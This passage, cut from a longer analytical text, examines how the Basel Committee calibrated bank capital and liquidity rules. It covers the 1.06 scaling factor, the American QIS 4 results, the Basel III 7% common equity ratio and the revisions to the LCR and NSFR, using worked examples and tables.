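To calculate the G10 average, the Committee weighted large banks by their capital within each country but gave every country the same weight, so a small country counted as much as the United States. *Basel's Third Quantitative Impact Study* (2003), a slide presentation of the results, reports that the 22 American participants would have had a fall of 6%, three times the G10 average. It also warns that supervisors had not reviewed the returns and that the results for individual banks might have substantial margins of error.

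Regulators disagreed about how far to trust the study. The Basel Committee (2003) said the results confirmed that the proposal produced requirements "broadly consistent" with its objectives. Danièle Nouy, then its secretary-general, called the results "convincing". John Hawke, then US Comptroller of the Currency and supervisor of the country's national banks, called them "not reliable", because banks had lacked data and misunderstood some of the rules. "We really need another QIS," he told Institutional Investor (*Basel under threat*).

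### How the Committee arrived at 1.06

The formula that banks tested in the study required capital for both expected and unexpected losses. Critics objected that a bank knows roughly what it will lose in an average year and covers it through interest rates and provisions, the money it sets aside for bad loans. After the study, the Committee accepted this objection and subtracted the average loss, which is the last term in the formula above. In the mortgage example, this lowers the requirement from €2.20 to €2.00.

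Banks now had to compare their provisions with their expected losses. A bank with too few provisions had to deduct the gap from its capital. A bank with more than enough could count the excess as capital, up to 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk.

No bank had filled in a return under the new formula, so the Committee adjusted the QIS 3 figures. The Deutsche Bundesbank describes the result as a rough re-estimation. If each bank used the approach it was most likely to adopt, capital requirements would fall by an average of 4.2% across the G10 but rise by 6.5% for German banks. The Bundesbank attributes the German increase partly to the state of the country's economy and to cautious estimates of loss given default (LGD).

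To close the gap, the Committee decided to multiply RWA for credit risk under the internal approaches by a single number. Suppose the old rules require 100, and the new ones require 85 for credit risk and 10 for operational risk. The new total is 95. The factor has to bring it back to 100 by raising only the credit part:

factor = (old total − new requirement for operational risk) ÷ new requirement for credit risk = (100 − 10) ÷ 85 ≈ 1.06

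Raising everything in proportion would take a factor of only 1.05. In the actual figures, a factor of 1.06 closed a gap of 4.2, so it must have applied to a part worth about 70 (4.2 ÷ 0.06) for every 100 of capital required under the old rules. The rest included operational risk, trading and loans under the standardised approach.

The Basel Committee's *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (May 2004) describes the factor of 1.06 as only the "current best estimate". The Committee planned to settle the number after banks had calculated their requirements under both sets of rules for a period. If the total then looked likely to miss the target, it was prepared to change the factor, possibly to less than one. It also set temporary floors, measured as a percentage of a bank's requirement under the old rules. The floor would be 95% in 2007 for banks on the foundation approach, then 90% in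 2008 and 80% in 2009 for banks on either internal approach.

The Committee chose a single factor to keep the level of capital separate from the design of the rules. Negotiators could argue about the relative risk of mortgages and company loans, and correct the total at the end. But a single factor cannot fix a mistake in one part of the formula. The factor raises the risk weight of the mortgage in the example from 25% to 26.5%, compared with 50% under Basel I.

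### QIS 4: the American results

The United States, Germany and South Africa each ran a fourth study in 2004. The American study caused the trouble. Four agencies conducted it: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They collected returns from 26 institutions, 15 of which had also taken part in QIS 3.

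The agencies asked only about the advanced approaches, since they meant to adopt no others, and added a detailed questionnaire on how each bank had produced its numbers. They considered the data better than those of QIS 3, although again nobody supervised the filings. The OCC's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* reports a 15.5% fall in the total capital requirement of the 26 institutions and a median fall of 26%. For Tier 1 capital alone, the falls are 22% and 31%.

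The agencies broke the total down by type of business, but only before adjusting for reserves. On that basis, the overall fall is 12.5%. The table shows the main items.

| American banks, QIS 4 | Share of requirement under Basel I | Change | Effect on total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, banks and governments | 33.9% | −21.9% | −7.4 |
| Residential mortgages | 11.1% | −61.4% | −6.8 |
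| Home-equity credit lines | 6.1% | −74.3% | −4.6 |
| Income-producing property | 4.0% | −41.4% | −1.7 |
| Credit cards | 6.1% | +66.0% | +4.0 |
| Operational risk | none | new | +9.2 |

A home-equity line lets homeowners borrow against the part of the house's value they own outright. Home-equity lines and mortgages together made up only 17% of the old requirement but reduced the total by more than 11 points.

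The study left out the 1.06 scaling factor, so it reported a larger fall than the Committee's text would have produced. Based on the portfolio shares, including it would probably have offset at most four or five of the 12.5 points.

#### Why the median fell further than the total

The total weights each institution by its required capital, as the Secretariat's composite bank does today, while the median counts every institution equally. Suppose one bank's requirement of 60 falls by 5%, and four other banks' requirements of 10 each fall by 20%, 26%, 30% and 40%. The total falls by 14.6%, but the median fall is 26%.

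Size accounts for only part of the difference in QIS 4. When the agencies weighted the median by the institutions' exposures, the median drop was still 21.7%. The rest of the difference must come from institutions whose requirements fell much less than that, or rose, which reduced the average drop.

The total was the right measure for the Committee because its aim concerned the whole system. But the FDIC has to pay when an individual bank fails, so a fall of more than a quarter at half the institutions was alarming regardless of the total.

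#### Different answers for the same loan

The results also varied widely from bank to bank. Some of this was to be expected, since the point of Basel II was to treat safe and risky banks differently. To find out how much of the variation reflected real risk, the agencies asked some of the banks about large company loans that several of them had made jointly. They also asked for estimates on mortgages with specified features, such as a borrower with a credit score of 720 and a loan worth 80% of the house. (The Committee later made regular use of such test portfolios.)

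Donald Powell, the chairman of the FDIC, described the results to a Senate committee in *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords* (Powell, 2005). He said banks gave identical mortgages risk weights from 5% to 80%. For the shared company loans, the other banks' requirements ranged from 30% below to 190% above those of the bank he used as a benchmark.

The agencies concluded that differences in data and methods explained more of the variation than differences in the banks' loans. Few banks had adjusted their LGDs for a downturn. Some counted only accounting losses and left out the cost of recovering the money. Those that included this cost used different discount rates. Many had data for fewer than the five to seven years that the rules required. Some of these differences would disappear as banks finished building their systems, but the rules allowed others, such as the choice of which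 past years to use. The agencies could not determine how much of the variation came from each kind of difference.

#### The effect of good times

QIS 3 took place in 2002, when the economy was under some strain, and QIS 4 in 2004, when conditions were much better. In good years, fewer borrowers default and banks move existing borrowers into better rating grades. Both lower the estimated PD. In the mortgage example, lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% cuts the requirement by 38% for the same houses and borrowers.

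The rules called for long-run averages, which were meant to prevent this. But a bank that assigns borrowers to grades according to their current condition will still report less risk in a boom, because more of its borrowers are in the good grades. The OCC and the other agencies estimated that, for certain portfolios, requirements could rise or fall by 20% or more between the peak and the trough of a cycle like those the United States had recently had.

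Part of the 15.5% fall therefore came from the timing of the study, but the agencies could not say how much. The rules and the sample had both changed since QIS 3, and the institutions new to QIS 4 had a record of lower loan losses. To separate these effects, the agencies would have needed data from the same banks, under the same rules, in a good year and a bad one.

The missing downturn adjustments and short data series also made the reported requirements too low. Other shortcomings made them too high, because few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have reduced their requirements, and some banks that lacked data chose cautious estimates. The agencies could not tell which errors had the larger effect.

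### The American response

In April 2005 the agencies delayed their proposed rule to study the results further. That September they announced a new plan in the Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Announce Revised Plan for Implementation of Basel II Framework* (2005). American banks would start in 2008, as Investment Executive reported, with more safeguards than the Committee had asked for. A bank's requirement could not fall below 95% of the old one in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third, and the floor would be lifted only when the bank's main federal regulator agreed. The agencies also kept the existing American leverage ratio, which measured exposure by total assets.

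Powell supported the plan but did not believe better data would solve the problem. The FDIC thought the Committee's formulas were themselves set to produce large reductions in capital requirements. The banks' estimates in QIS 4 had been cautious on average, and many banks had not yet claimed the full benefit of guarantees and hedges, so requirements might fall even further once the rules took effect.

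He supported the case for the leverage ratio with an FDIC calculation of what would happen if the banks in the study held only as much Tier 1 capital as they needed to count as well capitalised on the risk-based measure. American rules classed a bank as undercapitalised if its leverage ratio was below 4%. The banks of 3 of the 26 organisations would have fallen below that level under the existing risk weights, and those of 17 under Basel II. Banks normally hold more capital than they must, so this was not a forecast of 17 failures, but it showed that the leverage ratio would become the real limit for most large American banks.

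The FDIC and the joint summary differ on whether the formulas or the data were to blame. The summary calls the evidence inconclusive on whether QIS 4 overstated or understated the eventual requirements. The mortgage results give some support to Powell's view that the formulas were at fault. Mortgage requirements fell by 58% for large G10 banks on the advanced approach in QIS 3, by 61% for American banks in QIS 4, and later by 64% for large banks outside the United States in QIS 5. Faulty American data can't explain a result that also appeared in other countries and in a weaker economy. Banks everywhere may have underestimated mortgage losses, but a simpler explanation is that the formula produced much lower requirements even from ordinary estimates.

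### QIS 5 and the decision of May 2006

In late 2005, the Committee ran its last study before Basel II took effect. Banks from 31 countries took part, including every G10 country except the United States. The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) covers 56 large and 146 smaller G10 banks and about 155 banks from other countries. Where it could, the Committee added limited data from the 26 American institutions in QIS 4. It also began weighting countries by their banks' capital instead of equally.

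The workbook included the new formula and the factor of 1.06 for the first time. Even with the factor, requirements for large G10 banks fell by 6.8% on the approach each was most likely to use. Requirements for smaller G10 banks fell by 11.3%, mainly because they did more retail lending. Without the American data, which US regulators considered flawed, the fall for large banks was 4.5%, about a third smaller.

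The rules were giving banks the intended incentive to use advanced methods. Among large G10 banks that could calculate both, the foundation approach required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach. The advanced approach required 5.1% less than the foundation approach. But the Committee was missing its other aim of keeping total required capital constant.

The Committee could have raised the factor. If the credit requirements subject to it were about 65 of every 100 under the old rules, which roughly fits the published portfolio figures, restoring the old total would have taken a factor of about 1.06 × (65 + 6.8) ÷ 65, or 1.17.

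On 24 May 2006, the Basel Committee (2006) announced that it would keep the scaling factor of 1.06. It had concluded that the good economy had lowered the results, but it could not say precisely by how much. The data were also uncertain, especially banks' estimates of downturn losses. Few banks had fully included a downturn in their LGDs, and those that had tried had probably adjusted too little. The Committee expected national supervisors to keep banks well capitalised throughout the cycle, and its chairman, Jaime Caruana, said mechanisms were in place to do this. National authorities would keep monitoring capital requirements as the rules came into force.

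The decision was defensible. If a bank's requirement swings by 20% over a cycle, a study in a good year might find it 10% below its average. The 6.8% fall in 2005 was therefore compatible with no fall in the average over a whole cycle. Proper downturn estimates would also have raised the requirements. A higher factor chosen in a boom might have pushed requirements above what the Committee intended once conditions worsened.

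But the same uncertainty applied to the factor of 1.06 that the Committee kept. It came from a rough adjustment of QIS 3 returns, which the American agencies considered less reliable than those of QIS 4. The Committee had said in 2004 that it would use the factor if the total was going to miss the target, and the total had now missed it in two studies. The Committee asked for more certainty to change the number than it had needed to choose it, which gave the older estimate an advantage that the evidence did not justify.

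Even a capital requirement that averages 100 over the cycle is a problem if it falls to 90 in a boom and rises to 110 in a slump. It leaves banks with less capital when they are taking on risk, and they need more when they are making losses and new capital is hard to find. The Committee relied on supervisors to counteract this, and no impact study could show whether they would.

### What the crisis tested

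The crisis of 2007–2009 came too early to be a clean test of the scaling factor. In the United States, the federal banking and thrift agencies did not publish the final rule until 7 December 2007. Banks then had to adopt a plan, complete a trial period under both sets of rules, and pass through three transitional periods, so the large commercial banks went through the crisis under Basel I. In Europe, Basel II was new, and the floors limited how far requirements could fall. The crisis mainly tested the old level of capital, which the Committee had set out to preserve.

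That level was too low. If QIS 5 had been free of error and the Committee had raised the factor to 1.17, large banks would have faced a requirement of 100 instead of about 93. But the 8% minimum required as little as 2% of RWA in common equity, while the median of the worst losses that the Committee collected in 2010 was about 4% of RWA. After the crisis, the Committee raised the common equity requirement to 7%, including the buffer. Correcting a 6.8% shortfall would not have brought banks close to that.

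The Committee's choice of measure made this worse, because it tried to keep total capital constant, including the weaker kinds. In QIS 5, the Tier 1 requirement of large G10 banks fell by 10.6%, more than the 6.8% fall in the total. Even if the Committee had met its aim exactly, Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses best, could still have declined.

Holding total capital constant had practical advantages. Thirteen countries had to agree on a long and technical text, and they could hardly have done so while also arguing about whether banks should hold 50% more capital. The fixed total also gave the impact studies a definite purpose. But the Committee spent four years using them to measure how far the new rules were from that total, without examining whether the total was appropriate.

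Other failings did lie in the data. The clearest was in housing, the centre of the American losses. In QIS 4, the average PD for home-equity lines was 0.33% and the average LGD on the amounts drawn was about 41%. Together they imply a loss of around 13 cents a year on every $100 lent. Banks had based such estimates on short histories that often missed a bad period, and the estimates cut the capital requirement by 74%. The American agencies saw the weakness and delayed their rule, so these estimates never set American banks' capital in the crisis. Banks elsewhere had reported a similar cut for mortgages, and the Committee went ahead with Basel II.

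The crisis also confirmed the doubts about banks assigning different risk weights to the same loan. If two banks give one mortgage risk weights of 5% and 80%, investors can't tell much from their capital ratios. The American agencies had had evidence of this problem since 2005. The Basel Committee later said its final Basel III reforms were meant to "restore credibility" in the calculation of risk-weighted assets.

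The banks' returns barely captured some of the most important risks. Under the internal approach, the safest slices of top-rated securitisations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in layers, had a risk weight of only 7%, so a bank needed €0.56 of capital for every €100 it held. Banks could report how many of these securities they owned, but the study took the rating agencies' grades as given, and many turned out to be far too high. Most banks could not yet apply the new rules for trading. The capital requirement also did not cover the risk that a bank's lenders would suddenly withdraw their money. Powell had listed this among the gaps in Basel II in 2005, but the Committee introduced liquidity ratios only after the crisis.

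### The end of the factor

The factor of 1.06 was meant to preserve the total capital that banks had to hold. After the crisis, the Basel Committee set out to raise both the quality and the level of capital, so the factor no longer served its original purpose. It stayed in the rules, however, and continued to add 6% to RWA for credit risk at banks that used internal models.

The Committee removed the scaling factor in its December 2017 reforms, which also restricted the use of internal models and introduced the output floor. Most member countries now apply the new standards for credit risk, so the factor applies only where the older rules are still in force.

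## Basel III, 2010–2014: the 7% capital ratio and the liquidity ratios

For Basel II, the Committee had fixed the total amount of capital in advance and used impact studies to stay close to it. After the crisis, it set the required capital ratio by considering how much banks could lose, then used an impact study to see how far short they fell. It also introduced two liquidity ratios, but had much weaker evidence about how severe a liquidity shortage could be.

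### A minimum and a buffer from the record of losses

The working group on calibration, chaired by Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for evidence on the minimum and the buffer separately. For the minimum, it wanted to know how much capital a bank needs for creditors and trading partners to regard it as viable.

Nobody can observe that amount directly. The Basel Committee noted that the capital creditors expect depends partly on what regulators already require, so estimating the amount from creditors' behaviour would be circular. The group instead used the worst yearly losses, which had a median of about 4% of RWA, as described above. Excluding the samples in which even the 99th-percentile result was a profit, the median was 4.9%. Hirtle (2011), in *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?*, considered the 4.5% minimum consistent with these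 figures because the new rules would raise RWA, making the same losses a smaller share of it.

The percentile was chosen largely because data were scarce. The Basel II formula for loans is calibrated to a loss that banks would exceed once in a thousand years. Most samples had only 200 to 600 observations, too few to identify such a loss. The median of the samples' largest losses was about 5% of RWA, but the highest was 41.5%. A single year may also be too short a period for measuring losses. In the one country with quarterly figures, losses over two years were 20% to 35% larger than losses over one.

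For the buffer, the group looked at what had happened to banks in crises.

| Evidence for the buffer | Loss as a share of RWA |
|---|---|
| Banks that lost money in 2007–2009, worst stretch: average | 5.4% |
| The same banks: median | 3.2% |
| Earlier systemic crises, typical loss | 4–5% |
| Earlier, less systemic crises, typical loss | 1–3% |
| Stress tests of 2009, country averages that showed a fall in capital | 1.25–4% |

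The group had figures for 73 large banks in 14 countries, and nearly three-quarters of those banks made a profit over the whole crisis. The first two rows cover only ten countries and leave out the profitable banks. The earlier crises include those in the Nordic countries around 1990 and in Korea in 1997.

Hirtle put the typical crisis loss at 3% to 5.5% of risk-weighted assets and judged this compatible with a buffer of 2.5% to 5%. But in ordinary times banks need only the 2.5%. The rest is the countercyclical buffer, which national authorities may add when credit is growing too fast.

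The impact study of the same year put the average rise in large banks' RWA at 23%, so dividing the losses by 1.23 makes them comparable with the new buffer. The median loss falls from 3.2% of the old RWA to 2.6% of the new, and the average from 5.4% to 4.4%. The ordinary buffer the governors chose therefore almost exactly matches the median loss among banks that lost money. A bank that started at 7% and suffered the average loss would end at 2.6%, well below the minimum.

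The historical record probably understates potential losses, because banks that failed dropped out of the data, often before their worst losses appeared, and governments rescued others. On the other hand, tighter rules might make future losses smaller. A 2.5% buffer can be enough for a bank to survive but not enough for it to keep lending. The group also estimated that banks would need capital of 7% to 12% of risk-weighted assets to absorb crisis losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate.

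The group found that before the crisis, most risk-based ratios had done little to distinguish the banks that later got into severe trouble from the rest. The exception was the ratio of tangible common equity, which leaves out items such as goodwill, to RWA. In the larger of two samples, it averaged 5.75% at the troubled banks and 7.66% at the others at the end of 2006. Simple ratios of capital to total assets separated the troubled banks from the others more reliably. These findings supported the move to common equity, but they also suggested that the risk weights had carried little information, which was awkward for the whole approach.

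### What more capital would cost the economy

A second group approached the level from the other side, by comparing the cost of higher capital with the benefit of fewer banking crises. The method, set out in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), is a short chain of multiplications:

yearly benefit = reduction in the yearly probability of a crisis × output lost in a crisis

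Historically, countries had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average, a probability of 4% to 5% a year. The median estimate of the total output lost because of a crisis, including losses in later years, was 63% of one year's output. Lowering the annual probability of a crisis by one percentage point is therefore worth about 0.6% of output every year.

To estimate the costs, the group assumed banks would pass the whole expense on to borrowers. Raising the capital ratio by one percentage point would then add 0.13 percentage points to loan rates and lower output by 0.09%. The table shows the results, as a percentage of yearly output, for higher capital alone compared with a starting ratio of 7%.

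| Capital ratio, old definitions | Cost | Net benefit if crises do only temporary damage | Net benefit with moderate permanent damage | Net benefit with large permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 13% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

The best ratio is 10% if economies recover fully from crises, 13% if they suffer moderate lasting damage, and at least 15% if the lasting damage is large. Setting the ratio too low would cost more than setting it too high. Choosing 13% when 10% was right would cost 0.12% of output a year, while choosing 10% would cost 0.25% if 13% was right and 1.03% if the lasting damage was large.

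The least certain part of the analysis is the effect of capital on the probability of a crisis. The group's models suggest that raising the capital ratio from 7% to 8% reduces the probability three times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%, but the Basel Committee conceded that the rate of decline is very hard to estimate. It also warned against inferring a particular requirement from the results. The ratio in the table is tangible common equity divided by risk-weighted assets under the old rules, and it counts all such equity banks hold, whether or not a rule requires it.

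### The impact study and the timetable

Meanwhile, banks were calculating what the proposals would require of them. They reported balance sheets for the end of 2009, and the Secretariat received the first returns in May 2010. The governors changed parts of the package in July, so the Committee asked the banks for more data in September. The Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010), published in December, covers 263 banks from 23 of its 27 member jurisdictions, though some banks could not supply every figure.

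| End of 2009 | Group 1 (94 banks) | Group 2 (169 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity before deductions ÷ old RWA | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| CET1 ratio under Basel III | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Reduction in CET1 capital from deductions | 41.3% | 24.7% |
| Increase in RWA | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Shortfall at 4.5% | €165bn | €8bn |
| Shortfall at 7% | €577bn | €25bn |
| Profits after tax in 2009, before distributions | €209bn | €20bn |

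Most of the fall in the ratio came from the stricter definition of capital. The largest deduction was goodwill, the amount a bank paid for another company above the value of that company's net assets, which removed 19% of large banks' common equity. Deferred tax assets removed another 7%. These are mostly future tax savings that a bank can use only if it makes profits, so they are of little use when it is failing. The rise in RWA came mainly from trading and from the risk that partners in derivatives contracts would not pay.

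The 11.1% figure somewhat exaggerates the change because it counts common equity before deductions, including those that countries already made elsewhere in the calculation. The Tier 1 ratio, which banks did use, fell from 10.5% to 6.3%. Some banks that probably had a shortfall could not supply adequate data, so the totals in the table are likely too low.

When the governors announced the 7% on 12 September 2010, they already had preliminary results. The announcement, the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), reports that large banks would need "a significant amount of additional capital", then sets out the timetable. Banks would have to meet a common equity minimum of 3.5% in 2013, 4% in 2014 and 4.5% in 2015. The new deductions would come in over five years from 2014. The buffer would start at 0.625% in 2016 and reach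 2.5% in 2019.

The loss data therefore mainly informed the level of the ratio, while the impact study mainly informed how quickly it was introduced. The separation was not perfect, because the same governors had both sets of figures and might have hesitated over a ratio that left banks €1.5 trillion short. Some definitions also became milder while the data were coming in. For example, the Committee dropped a fivefold multiplier from its first proposal on derivatives.

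The governors gave large banks more than eight years to make up the missing €577 billion, much longer than the figures required. If profits had stayed at their 2009 level and the banks had kept all of them, they would have covered the shortfall in under three years. Between 2004 and 2007 they had kept an average of 62% to 69% of their profits after dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If they had kept two-thirds, they would have needed a little over four years.

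Another group had estimated the effect of the transition on the economy and expected at most a modest loss of output with suitable transition arrangements, according to the BIS's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity*. Langton (2010), in *Benefits of increased capital and liquidity requirements for banks outweigh costs*, reported that a two-year phase-in would reduce output slightly more, but that extending the period beyond four years made little difference. The best argument for a longer period is that the banks with the largest shortfalls were unlikely to be the most profitable.

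Large banks moved far ahead of the schedule. The later rows of this table come from the Basel Committee's *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2011* and *Quantitative impact study results published* (2012), and The Global Treasurer's *Basel Committee Updates Basel III Monitoring Exercise* (2013).

| Group 1 banks | CET1 ratio, full Basel III | Shortfall at 4.5% | Shortfall at 7% |
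|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 5.7% | €165bn | €577bn |
| June 2011 | 7.1% | €38.8bn | €485.6bn |
| End of 2011 | 7.7% | €11.9bn | €374.1bn |
| June 2012 | 8.5% | €3.7bn | €208.2bn |

The samples differ a little, and by the end of 2011 the last column also included the G-SIB surcharge, which did not exist in the 2010 study. Even so, the gap at 7% shrank by nearly two-thirds before any part of the requirement took effect. The assumption of a static balance sheet had made the rule look harder to meet than it was.

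### Was 7% too low?

In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, the agreement's best-known critics, called for equity of 20% to 30% of a bank's total assets, without risk weights. At a bank whose risk-weighted assets are half its total assets, the Basel requirement of 7% comes to 3.5% of total assets. Even the Committee's 3% leverage ratio would have been binding for about 42% of the large banks in the impact study.

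Their case depends on whether equity is expensive. Suppose a bank with €100 of assets has €5 of equity, on which shareholders expect 15%, and pays 3% on €95 of debt. Its funding costs €3.60 a year. If the bank replaces €5 of its debt with equity and shareholders still expect 15%, the cost rises to €4.20. But the same losses are now spread over twice as much equity, so each share is safer and shareholders should accept a lower return. If they accept 9%, the bank's funding still costs €3.60 a year.

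Economists call this the Modigliani–Miller theorem. It doesn't hold exactly, because taxes and government guarantees make debt cheaper for banks. Admati and Hellwig reply that these advantages are public subsidies, and that a bank's loss of a subsidy is not a cost to society.

In its assessment, the Basel Committee assumed that shareholders would continue to expect a return of nearly 15%, and acknowledged that this put its cost estimates close to an upper bound. With an expected return of 10%, a one-point rise in the capital ratio would raise loan rates by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.13. The Committee also cited American research by Kashyap, Stein and Hanson, who found that increasing equity by four percentage points of total assets would raise banks' funding costs by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points in the long run.

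Defenders of the 7% could answer that the old and new ratios are not directly comparable, and the impact study allows a rough conversion. Large banks had common equity of 11.1% of risk-weighted assets under the old rules, or about 8.5% after removing goodwill and other intangibles, which the assessment also leaves out. Under Basel III the same banks had 5.7%, so a point of the old ratio equalled about two-thirds of a point of the new one. The best ratios of 10% and 13% in the assessment become roughly 6.7% and 8.7%. This makes 7% about right on the mildest view of crises and one or two points too low on the median estimate, before counting the surcharge for G-SIBs and whatever banks hold above the requirement.

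But this answer keeps the assumption that the critics reject. If the cost of capital in the assessment is halved, the net benefit with moderate permanent damage is still rising at a capital ratio of 15%, the highest in the table. In *Basel III*, Angelini, Clerc and colleagues (2015) later used a wide range of economic models and also found that the reform's costs were well below its estimated benefits, although they took those benefits from the 2010 assessment.

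A more serious objection to very high requirements is that lending, and the risk of crises, may move to firms outside the rules. The assessment lists this possibility but does not measure it. The Committee's evidence does not cover requirements as high as 20% or 30% of total assets, so it can neither confirm nor refute the critics' figure. It does support their view that the requirement should have been higher, because 7% was at the low end of what the Committee's own analysis could justify.

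### Two ratios for a bank's cash

Capital can't help a bank that has run out of cash. In 2007 many banks with adequate capital got into difficulties because they could no longer borrow, as the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) recalls. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR) tests whether a bank could survive 30 days of severe stress:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%

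High-quality liquid assets are those a bank can turn into cash at once with little or no loss, mainly central bank reserves and government bonds. The bank calculates its outflows by multiplying each kind of deposit or borrowing by the share that customers are assumed to withdraw. It then subtracts the payments it expects to receive, up to 75% of the outflows.

The Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR) looks a year ahead and asks whether long-term assets have long-term funding:

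NSFR = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding ≥ 100%

For the net stable funding ratio, the bank multiplies each source of funding by a percentage that reflects how likely it is to stay, and each asset by a percentage that reflects how much lasting funding it needs.

The table applies the 2010 LCR rules and their 2013 replacements to a hypothetical bank with €100 billion of assets. The bank has €40 billion of insured household deposits, €8 billion of uninsured company deposits, and €14 billion borrowed from financial institutions for less than 30 days. It has also promised companies €3 billion of liquidity on demand. The table uses the lowest outflow rate each version allows for household deposits.

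| € billion | Amount | 2010 rate | 2010 result | 2013 rate | 2013 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured household deposits | 40 | 5% | 2.0 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Uninsured company deposits | 8 | 75% | 6.0 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Borrowing from financial institutions | 14 | 100% | 14.0 | 100% | 14.0 |
| Promised liquidity for companies | 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Expected inflows | | | −5.0 | | −5.0 |
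| Net outflows | | | 20.0 | | 14.3 |
| Reserves and government bonds | 16 | | 16.0 | | 16.0 |
| Company bonds rated A | 2 | not eligible | 0 | half of value | 1.0 |
| Liquid assets | | | 16.0 | | 17.0 |
| LCR | | | 80% | | 119% |

The bank goes from failing to passing by a comfortable margin without changing anything it does.

The rest of its funding is €10 billion borrowed from financial institutions for two to six months, €22 billion of bonds that run for more than a year, and €6 billion of capital. Under the final NSFR standard of October 2014, the capital and bonds count in full, the household deposits at 95%, the company deposits at 50%, and the borrowing from financial institutions not at all. That gives €70 billion of stable funding.

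On the asset side, the €16 billion of reserves and government bonds need 5% stable funding if all of them are bonds. The company bonds and €10 billion of company loans due within a month need 50%, €32 billion of low-risk mortgages 65%, and €40 billion of longer company loans 85%. The bank therefore needs €61.6 billion of stable funding, ignoring a small amount for the promised liquidity, and its NSFR is 114%. If it replaced €10 billion of its long-term bonds with three-month borrowing, the ratio would drop to 97% and the bank would fail the requirement.

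### From the first results to the changes of January 2013

The 2010 impact study was the first to test both ratios. Large banks averaged an LCR of 83% and an NSFR of 93%, while smaller banks averaged 98% and 103%. Fewer than half of all the banks met each standard. The Basel Committee put the missing liquid assets at €1.73 trillion and the missing stable funding at €2.89 trillion. These sums are not comparable with the capital shortfall, because a bank can close much of a liquidity gap by exchanging loans for government bonds or short-term borrowing for long-term. They also overlap, since one such exchange may improve both ratios.

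By then the Committee had already revised its first drafts. According to a press annex reprinted by ForexLive, it decided in July 2010 that the NSFR needed changes, largely because of how it treated banks that rely on household deposits compared with those that borrow in the markets. The 2010 study also lists the initial data returns, further analysis and industry comments as reasons for revising both ratios. The stated aim was a severe scenario, but not the worst case.

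The Committee expected to revise the ratios again, and it set an observation period from 2011 and promised to deal with unintended consequences. By June 2011 the average LCR had risen to 90% at large banks but was 83% at smaller ones, and the total shortfall was still €1.76 trillion (Basel Committee, summary of the results). In January 2012 the governors asked the Committee to reconsider which assets should count, what the inflow and outflow rates should be, and how banks could use their liquid assets in a crisis, and to finish by the end of the year (Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan, *流動性規制（流動性カバレッジ比率）に関するバーゼルⅢテキスト公表*, 2013).

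The revised LCR appeared in January 2013. The BIS's *Complete set of agreed changes to the formulation of the Liquidity Coverage* lists the new rates in the table above and several others. The outflow rate fell from 40% to 20% for fully insured company deposits, and from 100% to 40% for credit and liquidity that banks had promised to other banks. Lower-rated company bonds, some shares and some mortgage-backed securities could now count for up to 15% of a bank's liquid assets, at a discount of 25% to 50%. A few changes made the ratio stricter, mainly for derivatives and for services to investment funds and other trading clients.

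The governors also postponed the full requirement. Banks would need an LCR of only 60% in 2015, rising by ten points a year to 100% in 2019. The average large bank had an LCR of 90% under the stricter definition in mid-2011, so most banks already met the first requirements.

The clearest measure of the relaxation would be the average LCR of the same banks on the same date under both versions, but neither the governors' announcement nor its annexes gave it. The effect of the most important change, a cut in the outflow rate on some deposits from 75% to 40%, can be estimated from the 2010 returns. Among large banks, deposits from companies made up 15.9% of gross outflows and those from governments and various other bodies 9.7%, while inflows offset 22.2% of gross outflows. If all these deposits had carried the 75% rate, the cut would have raised the average LCR from 83% to about 98%. Some carried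 other rates, so the cut had a smaller effect, but the wider list of eligible assets would have raised the ratio further. A higher average LCR after January 2013 than before it is therefore poor evidence that banks had become more liquid.

### Correction or relaxation?

The governors presented the new rates as a correction, meant to reflect "actual experience in times of stress" (Basel Committee, *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard*, 2013). Reuters (2013) reported that central bank chiefs had "watered down" the measures and that banks had won a four-year delay. Mervyn King, who chaired the governors' group, called the agreement "a compromise between competing views from around the world".

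There is little to dispute about the timetable. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2013) openly explains that the requirements were phased in because some banking systems were under strain and banks needed to keep financing the economy. Both reasons concern what banks could bear at the time.

The outflow rates, by contrast, are claims about how depositors behave. The Japanese authorities describe a review based on impact studies and hearings with the industry. An impact study can measure how many company deposits banks have and how much liquidity a rate of 75% would require, but not whether companies withdraw 75% or 40% of their deposits in a panic. The Committee needed records of past runs to estimate that, and it published none with the change. Nearly all the important revisions also made the ratio easier to meet. Some of the original rates may well have been too high, because the Committee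 had set them quickly and with little data. But outsiders could not check whether 40% was a better estimate or just less costly for banks.

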